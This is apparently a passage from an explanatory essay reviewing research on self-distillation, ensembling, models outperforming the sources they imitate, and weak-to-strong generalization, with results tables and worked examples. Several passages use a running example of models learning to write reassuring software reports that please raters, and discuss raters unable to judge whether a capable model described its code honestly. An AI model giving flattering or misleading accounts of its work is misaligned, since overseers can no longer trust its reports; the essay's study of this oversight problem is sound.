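*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) extended this to many rounds, with a separately chosen λ in each. If S is the squared size of the truth in a pattern and N is the variance of the noise there, the ideal fit multiplies that pattern by S/(S + N). Ordinary ridge regression can adjust only the penalty, so it usually can't give every pattern its ideal fraction. Each round of self-distillation adds another adjustable number, and with r patterns of different strengths, r rounds are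 in principle enough to reach the ideal.

When the truth lies in a single pattern, the best student after r rounds of self-distillation can have about 1/r of the best teacher's error. A single round can fall far short of that improvement. But if all patterns are equally strong, or if the true rule's coefficients are equally large in every direction, no number of rounds beats a well-chosen penalty.

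Tuning explains the apparent contradiction with the collapse that Mobahi and colleagues found. When the student's λ can be chosen freely, some value always undoes an unhelpful round, so an extra round never makes the best achievable result worse.

Pareek and colleagues tested self-distillation on three public regression datasets of real data, and the results varied a lot. On the air quality dataset, test error fell from 2.01 for the best teacher to 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47% overall. On the dataset about household appliances' energy use, self-distillation did not help.

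The air-quality result is hard to describe as imitation because the best values of λ were −0.9 and −16.2. In the second round, the student's target was therefore 17.2 times the original label minus 16.2 times the previous model's output. The researchers needed held-out labelled examples to find these values, because the formula S/(S + N) depends on where the truth lies, and a teacher's outputs don't contain that information.

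### Noisy labels

For their classification experiments, Das and Sanghavi froze image networks already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on labels they had corrupted. The students trained with λ = 1, so they never saw the labels. The table gives the students' gain over their teachers in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. In the column for similar classes, wrong labels came only from the same group as the correct ones, so a shark might be labelled a ray but not a hamster.

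| Corrupted labels | Caltech-256, random | Food-101, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 1.12 | 2.11 | 4.19 |

Raising λ to 1.5 increased the gain on Caltech-256 at 50% corruption from 8.54 to 10.04 points, so anti-learning helped outside regression too.

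For a simplified two-class problem, they worked out how a student could correct labels that its teacher got wrong. In this model, examples resemble each other only if they belong to the same class. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat". The teacher partly fits the wrong label, but the many correctly labelled dogs pull its output towards "dog". It might give "dog" a probability of 0.4, which is still wrong but much closer to the truth than the original label's 0. The student trains on the 0.4, and the other dogs can now pull its output past 0.5.

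This works only when the share of wrong labels is within a certain range. If few are wrong, the teacher already gets everything right, and if too many are, the student can't correct them either. For one strength of regularisation, they proved that when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are wrong, the student corrects all the wrong labels and the teacher corrects none. But the student becomes less confident in the examples whose labels were right.

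Even at 50% corruption in the experiments, the correct label remained far more common than any particular wrong one. When CIFAR-100 labels changed only within groups of five similar classes, a shark had a 50% chance of being labelled "shark" and a 12.5% chance of getting each of the four alternatives. The students were therefore recovering the most common label among similar examples. If a supervisor labelled most sharks as rays, the same process would pull correctly labelled sharks towards "ray".

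### Students that fail to match their teachers

In kernel regression, each round of fitting finds the exact optimum. A neural network is trained by many small steps of gradient descent and may never reach the optimum. In self-distillation, the student could match its teacher perfectly by having the same parameters, but Stanton and colleagues found that students usually end up far from a perfect match.

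One experiment distilled a small image network, ResNet-20, into a student with the same architecture on CIFAR-100. After 300 passes through the data, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement was only 83%. Students that started from a blend with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final parameters reached nearly 100%, but those that started from a blend with 25% or less got stuck at different solutions. Giving the student the teacher's original random starting point made no difference to its agreement on test images.

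When teacher and student had the same architecture, students with lower fidelity, meaning they matched the teacher less closely on new inputs, were more accurate. When the researchers added computer-generated images to CIFAR-100, students of a single ResNet-56 agreed with it more often and became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, students became slightly more accurate as they agreed with it more. The group was much better than any student, so students had more to gain from copying it.

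Agreement can also be a misleading measure of copying. Stanton and colleagues compared each student taught by such a group of models with another student taught by a separately trained group. The second student often agreed with the first group almost as much as the first group's own student did. Much of the agreement evidently arose because all the models classified the same images correctly.

In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in the disagreements between student and teacher, since random ones would not produce a gain. They compared the probabilities that the two gave to the teacher's top answer on each example, across more than 20 combinations of network and dataset. In most combinations, the student exaggerated the teacher's high or low confidence. Students trained on images were typically even less confident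 than the teacher where its confidence was low, while those trained on text were more often even more confident where its confidence was high. Some students with a different architecture from their teacher's showed neither pattern.

They traced this to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. In linear regression, after training for a time t, a model has learned a share 1 − e^(−dt) of a pattern with eigenvalue d. If the teacher stops at time T and the student then trains on its outputs for a time t, the student's share is

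(1 − e^(−dt)) × (1 − e^(−dT))

This formula contains no penalty. With the eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.25 again and both times equal to 1, the teacher learns fractions 1.00, 0.63 and 0.22 of the three patterns, and the student learns 1.00, 0.40 and 0.05. If only the strongest pattern is true, the squared error is 0.45 for the teacher and 0.16 for the student. The student must also stop early, because with unlimited time its first factor would reach 1 and it would match its teacher.

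Nagarajan and colleagues proved that whenever the teacher and student have learned a stronger pattern equally well, the student has learned less of a weaker one. They then found the same bias in small neural networks trained on images of digits. They define early stopping differently from Mobahi and colleagues, which is why the two accounts appear to conflict. Mobahi and colleagues use the term for a looser error tolerance, and say that its effect is the opposite of self-distillation's. Nagarajan and colleagues use it for ending gradient descent before it has converged, and self-distillation strengthens the effect of stopping early in this sense.

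To connect this bias with accuracy, they mislabelled some of the CIFAR-100 training images. The teacher gave low probabilities to the wrong labels, and the student gave them even lower ones. The student was about 3% more accurate than its identical teacher.

The same bias can do harm. They trained one ResNet-56 teacher until it got every CIFAR-100 training image right, and another that got only half right. Self-distillation helped with the first teacher and hurt with the second. Switching to the original labels partway through training had the opposite effect, making the first teacher's students worse and the second's better. Self-distillation also hurt on ImageNet, where their ResNet-18 teacher had only 78% accuracy on the training images. They suggest that such a teacher has not yet learned some important patterns of middling strength, and that the student learns even less of them. This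 matches the second worked example, where the truth lay in the middle pattern.

### Strong teachers and flat minima

Many demonstrations of self-distillation used weak teachers, so better training might have produced the same gains. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. Mobahi and colleagues had reported a student that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 81.3%. Pham and colleagues trained a smaller network to 95.56%, and its student still improved on it, reaching 95.84%. On CIFAR-100, their teacher reached 78.22% and its student reached 80.71%.

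Further rounds brought little improvement. In one typical chain on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Pham and colleagues use this as evidence against the multi-view theory, in which a student adds its own features to its teacher's and should therefore keep improving. The results also don't closely match the smooth rise and fall in the kernel example. The changes are only a few tenths of a point, and the researchers kept whichever model scored best on the test images in each round, so I wouldn't read much into any single step.

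Their own explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the student's final parameters. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and several studies have linked flatness to better performance on new data. On CIFAR-10, the first student's minimum was flatter than its teacher's, but the minima did not consistently get flatter in later rounds.

However, the link between flatness and accuracy is weak, so flatter minima may accompany the students' gains without causing them. Pham and colleagues also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks flat minima directly. The distilled students had flatter minima than these networks, but without extra data augmentation the networks were more accurate, at 96.25% against at most 95.84% for the ResNet-18 students. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first student was more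 accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) although its minimum was slightly sharper.

### Students of untrained teachers

All these teachers had learned something from labels. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) instead used untrained networks with random parameters as teachers. The students learned to reproduce the teachers' outputs on ordinary photographs, with no correct labels in the loss.

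A student's answers mean nothing in this set-up, so the researchers measured its internal features. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its features using correct labels, and recorded the classifier's accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy of the same kind of classifier applied directly to the pixels. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Untrained teacher | Student | Raw pixels |
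|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 35.50 | 46.02 | 39.02 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 36.55 | 51.98 | 39.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 11.58 | 21.50 | 14.07 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 12.05 | 26.62 | 14.07 |

The students' features were better than raw pixels, even though their teachers' features were worse. Dark knowledge can't explain this, because the teachers had none. The photographs mattered, since students trained on random noise learned much poorer features.

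These students started with almost exactly their teachers' parameters. Students that started from independent parameters also improved, but more slowly and by less. In the trained networks of Stanton and colleagues, however, students that started close to the teacher became nearly perfect copies of it.

The 46% accuracy is far below the roughly 95% that the same architecture reaches with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Fitting a random teacher improved the student's features, but they became useful for naming objects only when the linear classifier learned from correct labels, which supplied the information about which answers people wanted.

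## Ensembling and averaging over several sources

A student might also outperform its teacher by combining what the teacher learned with what the student would have learned on its own. Ensembles combine networks in a similar way. Researchers train several networks separately and average their outputs, and the average is usually more accurate than any single member. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that self-distillation is a hidden form of ensembling, with the student and its teacher as the two members.

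"Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning" starts from a puzzle about ordinary ensembles. Networks that differ only in their random seed all reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images and almost the same accuracy on the test images, yet averaging the outputs of ten of them raises test accuracy by three to five percentage points. The networks must therefore make different mistakes, although they all learned from the same images in the same way.

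### Several features for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that most images contain more than one feature that identifies the class, a property they call multi-view. Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. It can recognise a car by its wheels or headlights, and a cat by its eyes or ears. In 80% of the photographs both features of the class are visible, and the other 20% show only one. Many photographs also contain a faint trace of the other class, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

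A network trained on hard labels first learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which. If it learns wheels for cars and ears for cats, it can classify 90% of the training photographs. Once the network is confident about those photographs, they have almost no further influence on training. The remaining 10%, cars without visible wheels and cats without visible ears, are too few for the network to learn a new feature from, so it memorises them from incidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 90% on new ones.

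In an ensemble, some members recognize cars by their wheels and others by their headlights, so the averaged prediction is correct for nearly every photograph. A student can learn to detect all of these features from the ensemble's soft labels. Given a car whose headlights resemble a cat's eyes, the ensemble assigns "cat" a small probability, because some members have learned to detect eyes. A student that recognizes cats only by their ears assigns "cat" a probability near zero. To match the ensemble, it has to learn to detect eyes, even though it already classifies the photograph correctly.

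In this account, dark knowledge plays a role even when there are only two possible answers, so the account might explain the gains Sultan found on two-answer tasks. It doesn't explain why shuffled soft labels help, since shuffling assigns the faint traces to the wrong classes.

### The proved errors

Allen-Zhu and Li proved their results for two-layer networks on artificial data with two features per class. Let μ be the share of examples that clearly show only one feature. A single network has a test error of about 0.5μ, because it misclassifies the single-feature examples that show the feature it didn't learn. The error is at most 0.01μ for an ensemble or a single student distilled from it, and at most 0.26μ for a self-distilled student.

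The bound for self-distillation follows from counting features. On their own, the student and teacher would each learn one feature per class, and for about half of the classes it would be the same one. In those classes, the student still misses half of the single-feature examples. In the rest, it learns both features and makes almost no mistakes. If μ is the share of single-feature examples, the student's error is therefore about ½ × ½ × μ, or 0.25μ.

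This student has more help than most born-again networks had. It first trains on the correct labels until it fits them, and only then trains to match its teacher. The matching step raises the student's outputs where the teacher's are higher but never lowers them, so this step doesn't push the student to drop features its teacher lacks. The theorem doesn't cover a student that sees only its teacher's outputs, but such a student may still learn features of its own, because a teacher with perfect training accuracy ranks the correct class first on the training images.

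The artificial data contain no wrong labels, so the theory doesn't explain how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes on the training examples. It also doesn't distinguish features that a supervisor meant to reward from features that merely predict the labels. The reassuring tone that raises people's ratings of software reports is a feature of the second kind, and a student that learns features from several networks would probably learn it too.

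### Tests on real images

The table shows CIFAR-100 test accuracy, in per cent, for three of the six networks that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. Each ensemble has ten members.

| Network | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 83.81 | 83.56 |

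All six networks showed the order that the theory predicts, but the sizes of the gains fit less well. With ResNet-28-2, the student of the ensemble kept 56% of the ensemble's gain, while the theory predicts nearly all of it. The self-distilled student kept 37%, while the theory predicts about half.

Other experiments suggest that real images contain redundant features. Allen-Zhu and Li plotted which parts of a car photograph ten networks relied on, and found that the parts differed from network to network. They also trained new networks on an intermediate layer of an existing one and removed seven-eighths of that layer's channels. For ResNet-28-4, a single network's accuracy fell from 79.10% to 76.88%, but the ensemble's fell only from 82.64% to 82.24%. On artificial inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which lack such separate features, ensembles were generally no better than their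 members.

### Kernels against networks

A result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the regularisation account. That account was worked out for kernel regression, so kernel models should show the benefit clearly. Allen-Zhu and Li tested kernel models derived from neural networks, which use a fixed set of features from a network with random parameters. Training only sets the weight on each feature.

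Self-distilled kernel models were more accurate than a single model in only 3 of 13 comparisons, while self-distilled neural networks were more accurate in all 12 of theirs. In one kernel comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 31.90% to 27.64%. The test was somewhat harder for the kernels, because the researchers compared each kernel student with the best of ten single models and each network student with the average of ten. That might explain the small losses, but probably not the four-point drop on CIFAR-100.

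Ensembles also worked differently for kernel models and neural networks. Averaging ten kernel models improved accuracy, but training all ten together as one large model improved it more, which suggests that the benefit came from having more features to choose from. With ResNet-28-2, training ten networks together gave 73.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100, worse than a single network and far below the ensemble's 81.13%. Networks seem to need separate training to learn different features.

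The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they explain different kinds of gain. Shrinking weak patterns helps by removing noise, but the CIFAR labels are mostly correct. Das and Sanghavi found gains only with corrupted labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) also reports gains with noisy labels, in a test of telling cats from dogs using frozen features. Self-distillation improved performance by about 5% with a moderate amount of training data and hardly at all with a large amount. Much of the benefit remained when the teacher passed on only hard labels, so that part did not depend on dark knowledge. Noise removal is therefore a better candidate for explaining gains on noisy labels, and multi-view learning for gains on clean ones, where the student can learn new features.

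### Whether repeated rounds add up

Pham and colleagues, who found that repeated rounds brought little improvement, also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks into single students. The students improved as the ensembles grew but never matched them, whereas according to the theory a student should come very close.

How much the repeated rounds count against the theory depends on how large the later gains should be, and the theorem covers only one round. If later students added features in the same random way, the error from missing features would halve each time, so each gain would be half the previous one. In the CIFAR-10 chain described earlier, accuracy rose by about 0.2 points in the first round, so the second should have added about 0.1. A gain that small would be easy to miss, but accuracy instead fell at all three of the weights tested for the correct labels. The evidence against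 the theory is much weaker with extra data augmentation, where accuracy rose in every round at two of the three weights, in one case from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%.

Allen-Zhu and Li don't seem to have published a direct reply, but their results suggest part of one. They distilled the ResNet-28-2 ensemble into ten students, which averaged 78.94% on CIFAR-100, and then averaged the students' outputs. This second ensemble reached 80.35%, less than the original ensemble's 81.13%, although its members were individually better. They conclude that students trained on soft labels learn much the same features, and that differences between networks come from hard labels. If so, a chain of distilled students would soon run out of new features to learn. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that the outputs of student and teacher became more alike with each round. Running out of new features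 could explain why accuracy levels off, but not why it falls.

Language models have since shown both kinds of gain. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. Their best single model had a loss of 3.57 on new text (lower is better), and an ensemble of eight had 3.32. A single student distilled from the ensemble reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the improvement. A self-distilled student reached about 3.43, which is the loss they predict for an infinitely large single model trained on the same text.

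These students learned from a mixture of the original text and text the teacher had generated, so the teacher was not their only source of information. The researchers had already tuned the single model's regularisation, using up to 30 times the usual penalty on large parameters, so poor regularisation of the teacher probably doesn't explain the gain. They cite the multi-view theory as a possible explanation but didn't test it against others.

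### Chess models that outplay their sources

The members of these ensembles all learned from the same data. Language models also learn from many people, who make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform every person it imitates.

Suppose k experts each label a random share of the inputs, and expert i gives answer y to input x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that imitates the data perfectly outputs the average of these probabilities:

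f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model picks its answers at random according to f̄, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so this model never outperforms the best expert.

A model that imitates several sources can outperform each of them if it picks its answers at a low temperature. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier answers, and near 0 the model almost always gives the likeliest one. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one player makes a particular blunder and the other makes a different one. A model that imitates both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At temperature 1 it plays no better than they do, but near 0 it almost always plays the best move.

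The model in this example exactly copies the two players as a group, but still plays differently from either of them. Its low temperature makes it act like a majority vote. The same applies to a single expert whose mistakes are random, because the correct answer is still the most common one. Image classifiers normally report their most likely answer, so they already benefit from this.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record and were not given the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels.

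At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by over 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder in ways that others don't.

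Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a careless one rated 2000. The researchers found that stronger players chose more similar moves, although they could check this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

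### Combining different kinds of expertise

Majority voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model might still learn from the minority who know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can outperform its sources. Skill denoising is the averaging seen in chess. Skill selection means answering each question as the relevant specialists would. Skill generalisation means combining facts from different specialists to answer a question that none of them could.

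They tested all three by inventing a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulating experts who each knew only part of it. They then trained language models on short texts the experts wrote.

To test denoising, each expert was given random false beliefs about whatever it didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

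For selection, the experts specialised in different topics. Models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts a and b, the researchers proved that the model can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the experts' scores on a question, gₐ and g_b are the probabilities that each expert answered it in the data, and E is the average over test questions. On the whole, the better expert on a question must also write about it more. This is plausible for law or cryptography, where specialists write most of the detailed material. It is less obvious for questions of value, since people with better judgement don't necessarily write more about them.

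Generalisation, the hardest case, required the models to chain two facts when no single expert knew both, such as where a person works and which city that employer is in. They answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose above 60% when the models wrote out the intermediate step, which splits the question into two that some expert could answer.

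### When the sources share their errors

The benefit of voting depends on how far the voters' errors coincide. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges, it is right 83.7% of the time. If the three judges always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

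Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose that out of 100 questions, judges A and B are both wrong on 15, B and C on another 15, and A and C on a further 15. Each judge is wrong on 30 questions, but the majority is wrong on 45.

More judges don't solve the problem if their errors have a common cause. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N judges who are right. If each is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, it is

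p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose each of N judges is wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. If the judges are independent, the variance of the fraction who are wrong shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so on some questions a large part of the group will be wrong together.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the resulting limit on accuracy for one model of shared errors. Each judge has a hidden, normally distributed score for each question and errs when that score is too low. If different judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that even infinitely many judges with 70% accuracy would together be right only about 77% of the time, slightly less often than three equally accurate independent judges.

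In the software example, raters may differ in how carefully they read a report or how well they understand the code, and averaging reduces the errors these differences cause. But if nearly all raters find reassurance pleasant, averaging doesn't remove the resulting bias in their ratings, and a model that gives the most likely answer could show that bias more consistently than any one rater.

The errors of different AI models are also far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian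 Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general test, the models averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote reached 93.3%. On a set of safety preferences, which are closer to values, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote reached only 68.0%. Three independent judges, each 71% accurate, would have reached about 80% by majority vote. With only 300 safety comparisons, the small drop could be chance, but voting clearly didn't produce the expected gain.

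Adding eight other models, most of them weaker, raised the majority vote's accuracy on the safety preferences to 71.3%, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But some of the errors the models shared may not be errors, since a preference label only records someone's judgement.

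## Stronger students trained by weaker supervisors

Averaging can't remove an error that all the supervisors share, but a student that can already do the task correctly may not copy it. This possibility matters to AI developers, who steer current models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's responses and training reinforces the kind they prefer, so the method depends on people being able to tell good responses from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, its raters may not be able to tell whether the code is safe to run or whether the model has described it honestly.

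Nobody can yet directly test how well humans supervise models more capable than themselves, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one instead. The large model might learn to predict the small model's answers, including its mistakes, or it might infer the intended task from the flawed labels and do it as well as it can.

### Measuring the recovered gap

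The experiment has three steps. The researchers first train a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset, and this model becomes the supervisor. The supervisor then labels the other half, and a large pretrained model trains on those labels. Finally, a second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. The three scores give the PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

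An experiment with photographs gives a simple worked example. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a network that had learned from unlabelled photographs, with a new final layer trained on AlexNet's answers. It reached 64.2%, and the same network with correct labels reached 74.9%:

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.415

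The student recovered 41.5% of the gap. A smaller student was less accurate, at 60.7%, but recovered 58% of its gap because its ceiling was only 63.7%. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) can therefore fall as students become more accurate, if their ceilings rise faster.

The largest model in the main experiments had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

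### Language, chess and human preferences

The first tasks were 22 language benchmarks on science, common sense, sentiment, ethics and other subjects, which the researchers converted into yes-or-no questions. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Even very weak supervisors produced a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with both student size and supervisor size.

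The second task was to find the best next move in a chess puzzle. When the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, PGR could exceed 40%, but with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse at the puzzles than they had been before any puzzle training.

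The third task is the closest to learning what people want. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues used the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. An extra round of training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

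"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists as an open question why reward modelling went so much worse than the language benchmarks. The ceiling also means something different for reward modelling. Because the labels are raters' preferences, a PGR of 100% would show only that the student had learned to predict the raters, including any preference they had for reassuring answers.

### Encouraging the student to disagree

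Plain training penalises a student whenever it departs from the supervisor, even if the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the supervisor's label) + α × (cross-entropy with the student's own hard answer)

This is the same as training on one blended label, (1 − α) × the supervisor's probability + α × the student's hard answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the student's answer counts as a full "yes", and the blended label is

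0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Training now pushes the student slightly further towards its own answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once α reaches 0.5, the blended label can't favor the opposite answer, even if the supervisor gives that answer a probability of 1. So the supervisor can outweigh the student on a particular example only early in training.

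A student could satisfy the second term by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the method counts exactly half of each batch as "yes", choosing the examples the student rates most likely to be "yes". This works because the researchers had balanced the datasets, but it would be hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. It was slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help on the ChatGPT preference data, and OpenAI's summary of the research says the same.

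The researchers also tried ordinary regularisers, such as a stronger penalty on large parameters and limits on how much fine-tuning can change the model, but none helped significantly. Regularisation alone doesn't seem to produce the improvement, although the team did not tune each method carefully. Unlike a general penalty, the confidence loss uses the student's own prediction for each example.

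The supervisor may not want to preserve that opinion. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes using a weak model to teach GPT-4o-mini a style of answering. The researchers couldn't change the loss, so they approximated the confidence method by giving the student two answers to every question, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. The student became more accurate than with plain training but picked up less of the style. The same might happen with values. If a pretrained model tended to write reassuring software reports and its supervisor was trying to make it blunter, a method that gives weight to the student's own answers would preserve its habit of reassurance along with its knowledge of software.

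### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In bootstrapping, a weak supervisor trains a slightly stronger model, which then trains a stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess, where plain training had worked only when the supervisor and student were close in strength. Each chain had two intermediate models and used 50,000 new puzzles at every step. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a wide gap in strength had not been the main problem.

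A chain can also pass errors along, because the mistakes one student keeps become labels for the next. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* tested a chain with GPT-3.5 as the intermediate student and GPT-4o-mini as the final one. The intermediate step gave some protection, but the weak labels still lowered the final student's accuracy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that chains work better if each step uses their label filter, which judges an answer from the supervisor's internal activity. With this filter, gains built up from one student to the next, and the chain outperformed direct training by the weakest model. (Burns and colleagues had tried a cruder filter, the supervisor's own confidence, which helped only when the labels were very poor.)

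The filter also worked on competition mathematics, even though the supervisor solved only 4.3% of the test problems. A student that began at 10.9% reached 19.6% with unfiltered labels, 22.0% with filtered ones and 22.9% with correct ones. But training the filter requires some correct labels, which can come from a different benchmark in the same format. The filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A filter trained on questions with known answers might therefore fail to identify good judgements about values.

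### Which errors students copied

With unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments had limited data, but they still moved in that direction. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. It had seen each example at most once, so it was learning the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes rather than memorising individual examples.

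Stopping training when the student was most accurate would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. This isn't a usable method, since finding that moment requires correct labels. On language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, stopping then instead of choosing the stopping point with the supervisor's labels would have added about 15 points under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

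The researchers also measured how often students and supervisors agreed. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the student gives the same answer on 80. At least 10 of those shared answers must be wrong. The student outperforms the supervisor only if it copies fewer than 20 of the supervisor's 30 errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes.

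Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. On yes-or-no tasks, this is partly another measure of their higher accuracy, because a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. The result is still surprising, because larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for larger pretrained models to reproduce, at least with limited data. This resembles the earlier finding that students in self-distillation have difficulty matching their teachers.

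To find out how much depends on the kind of error, the researchers built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that answered science questions using some of a language model's internal features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

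They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a classifier that used 300 features. The student removed the noise but kept the systematic errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the classifier had been before the flips.

In another experiment, they flipped the labels of particular questions, such as the longest or shortest, while keeping the overall error rate the same. The PGRs varied enormously. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students started copying them much sooner than they did a real supervisor's mistakes. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. A bias towards reassuring software reports probably resembles the errors on long questions, because a language model can easily detect a reassuring tone.

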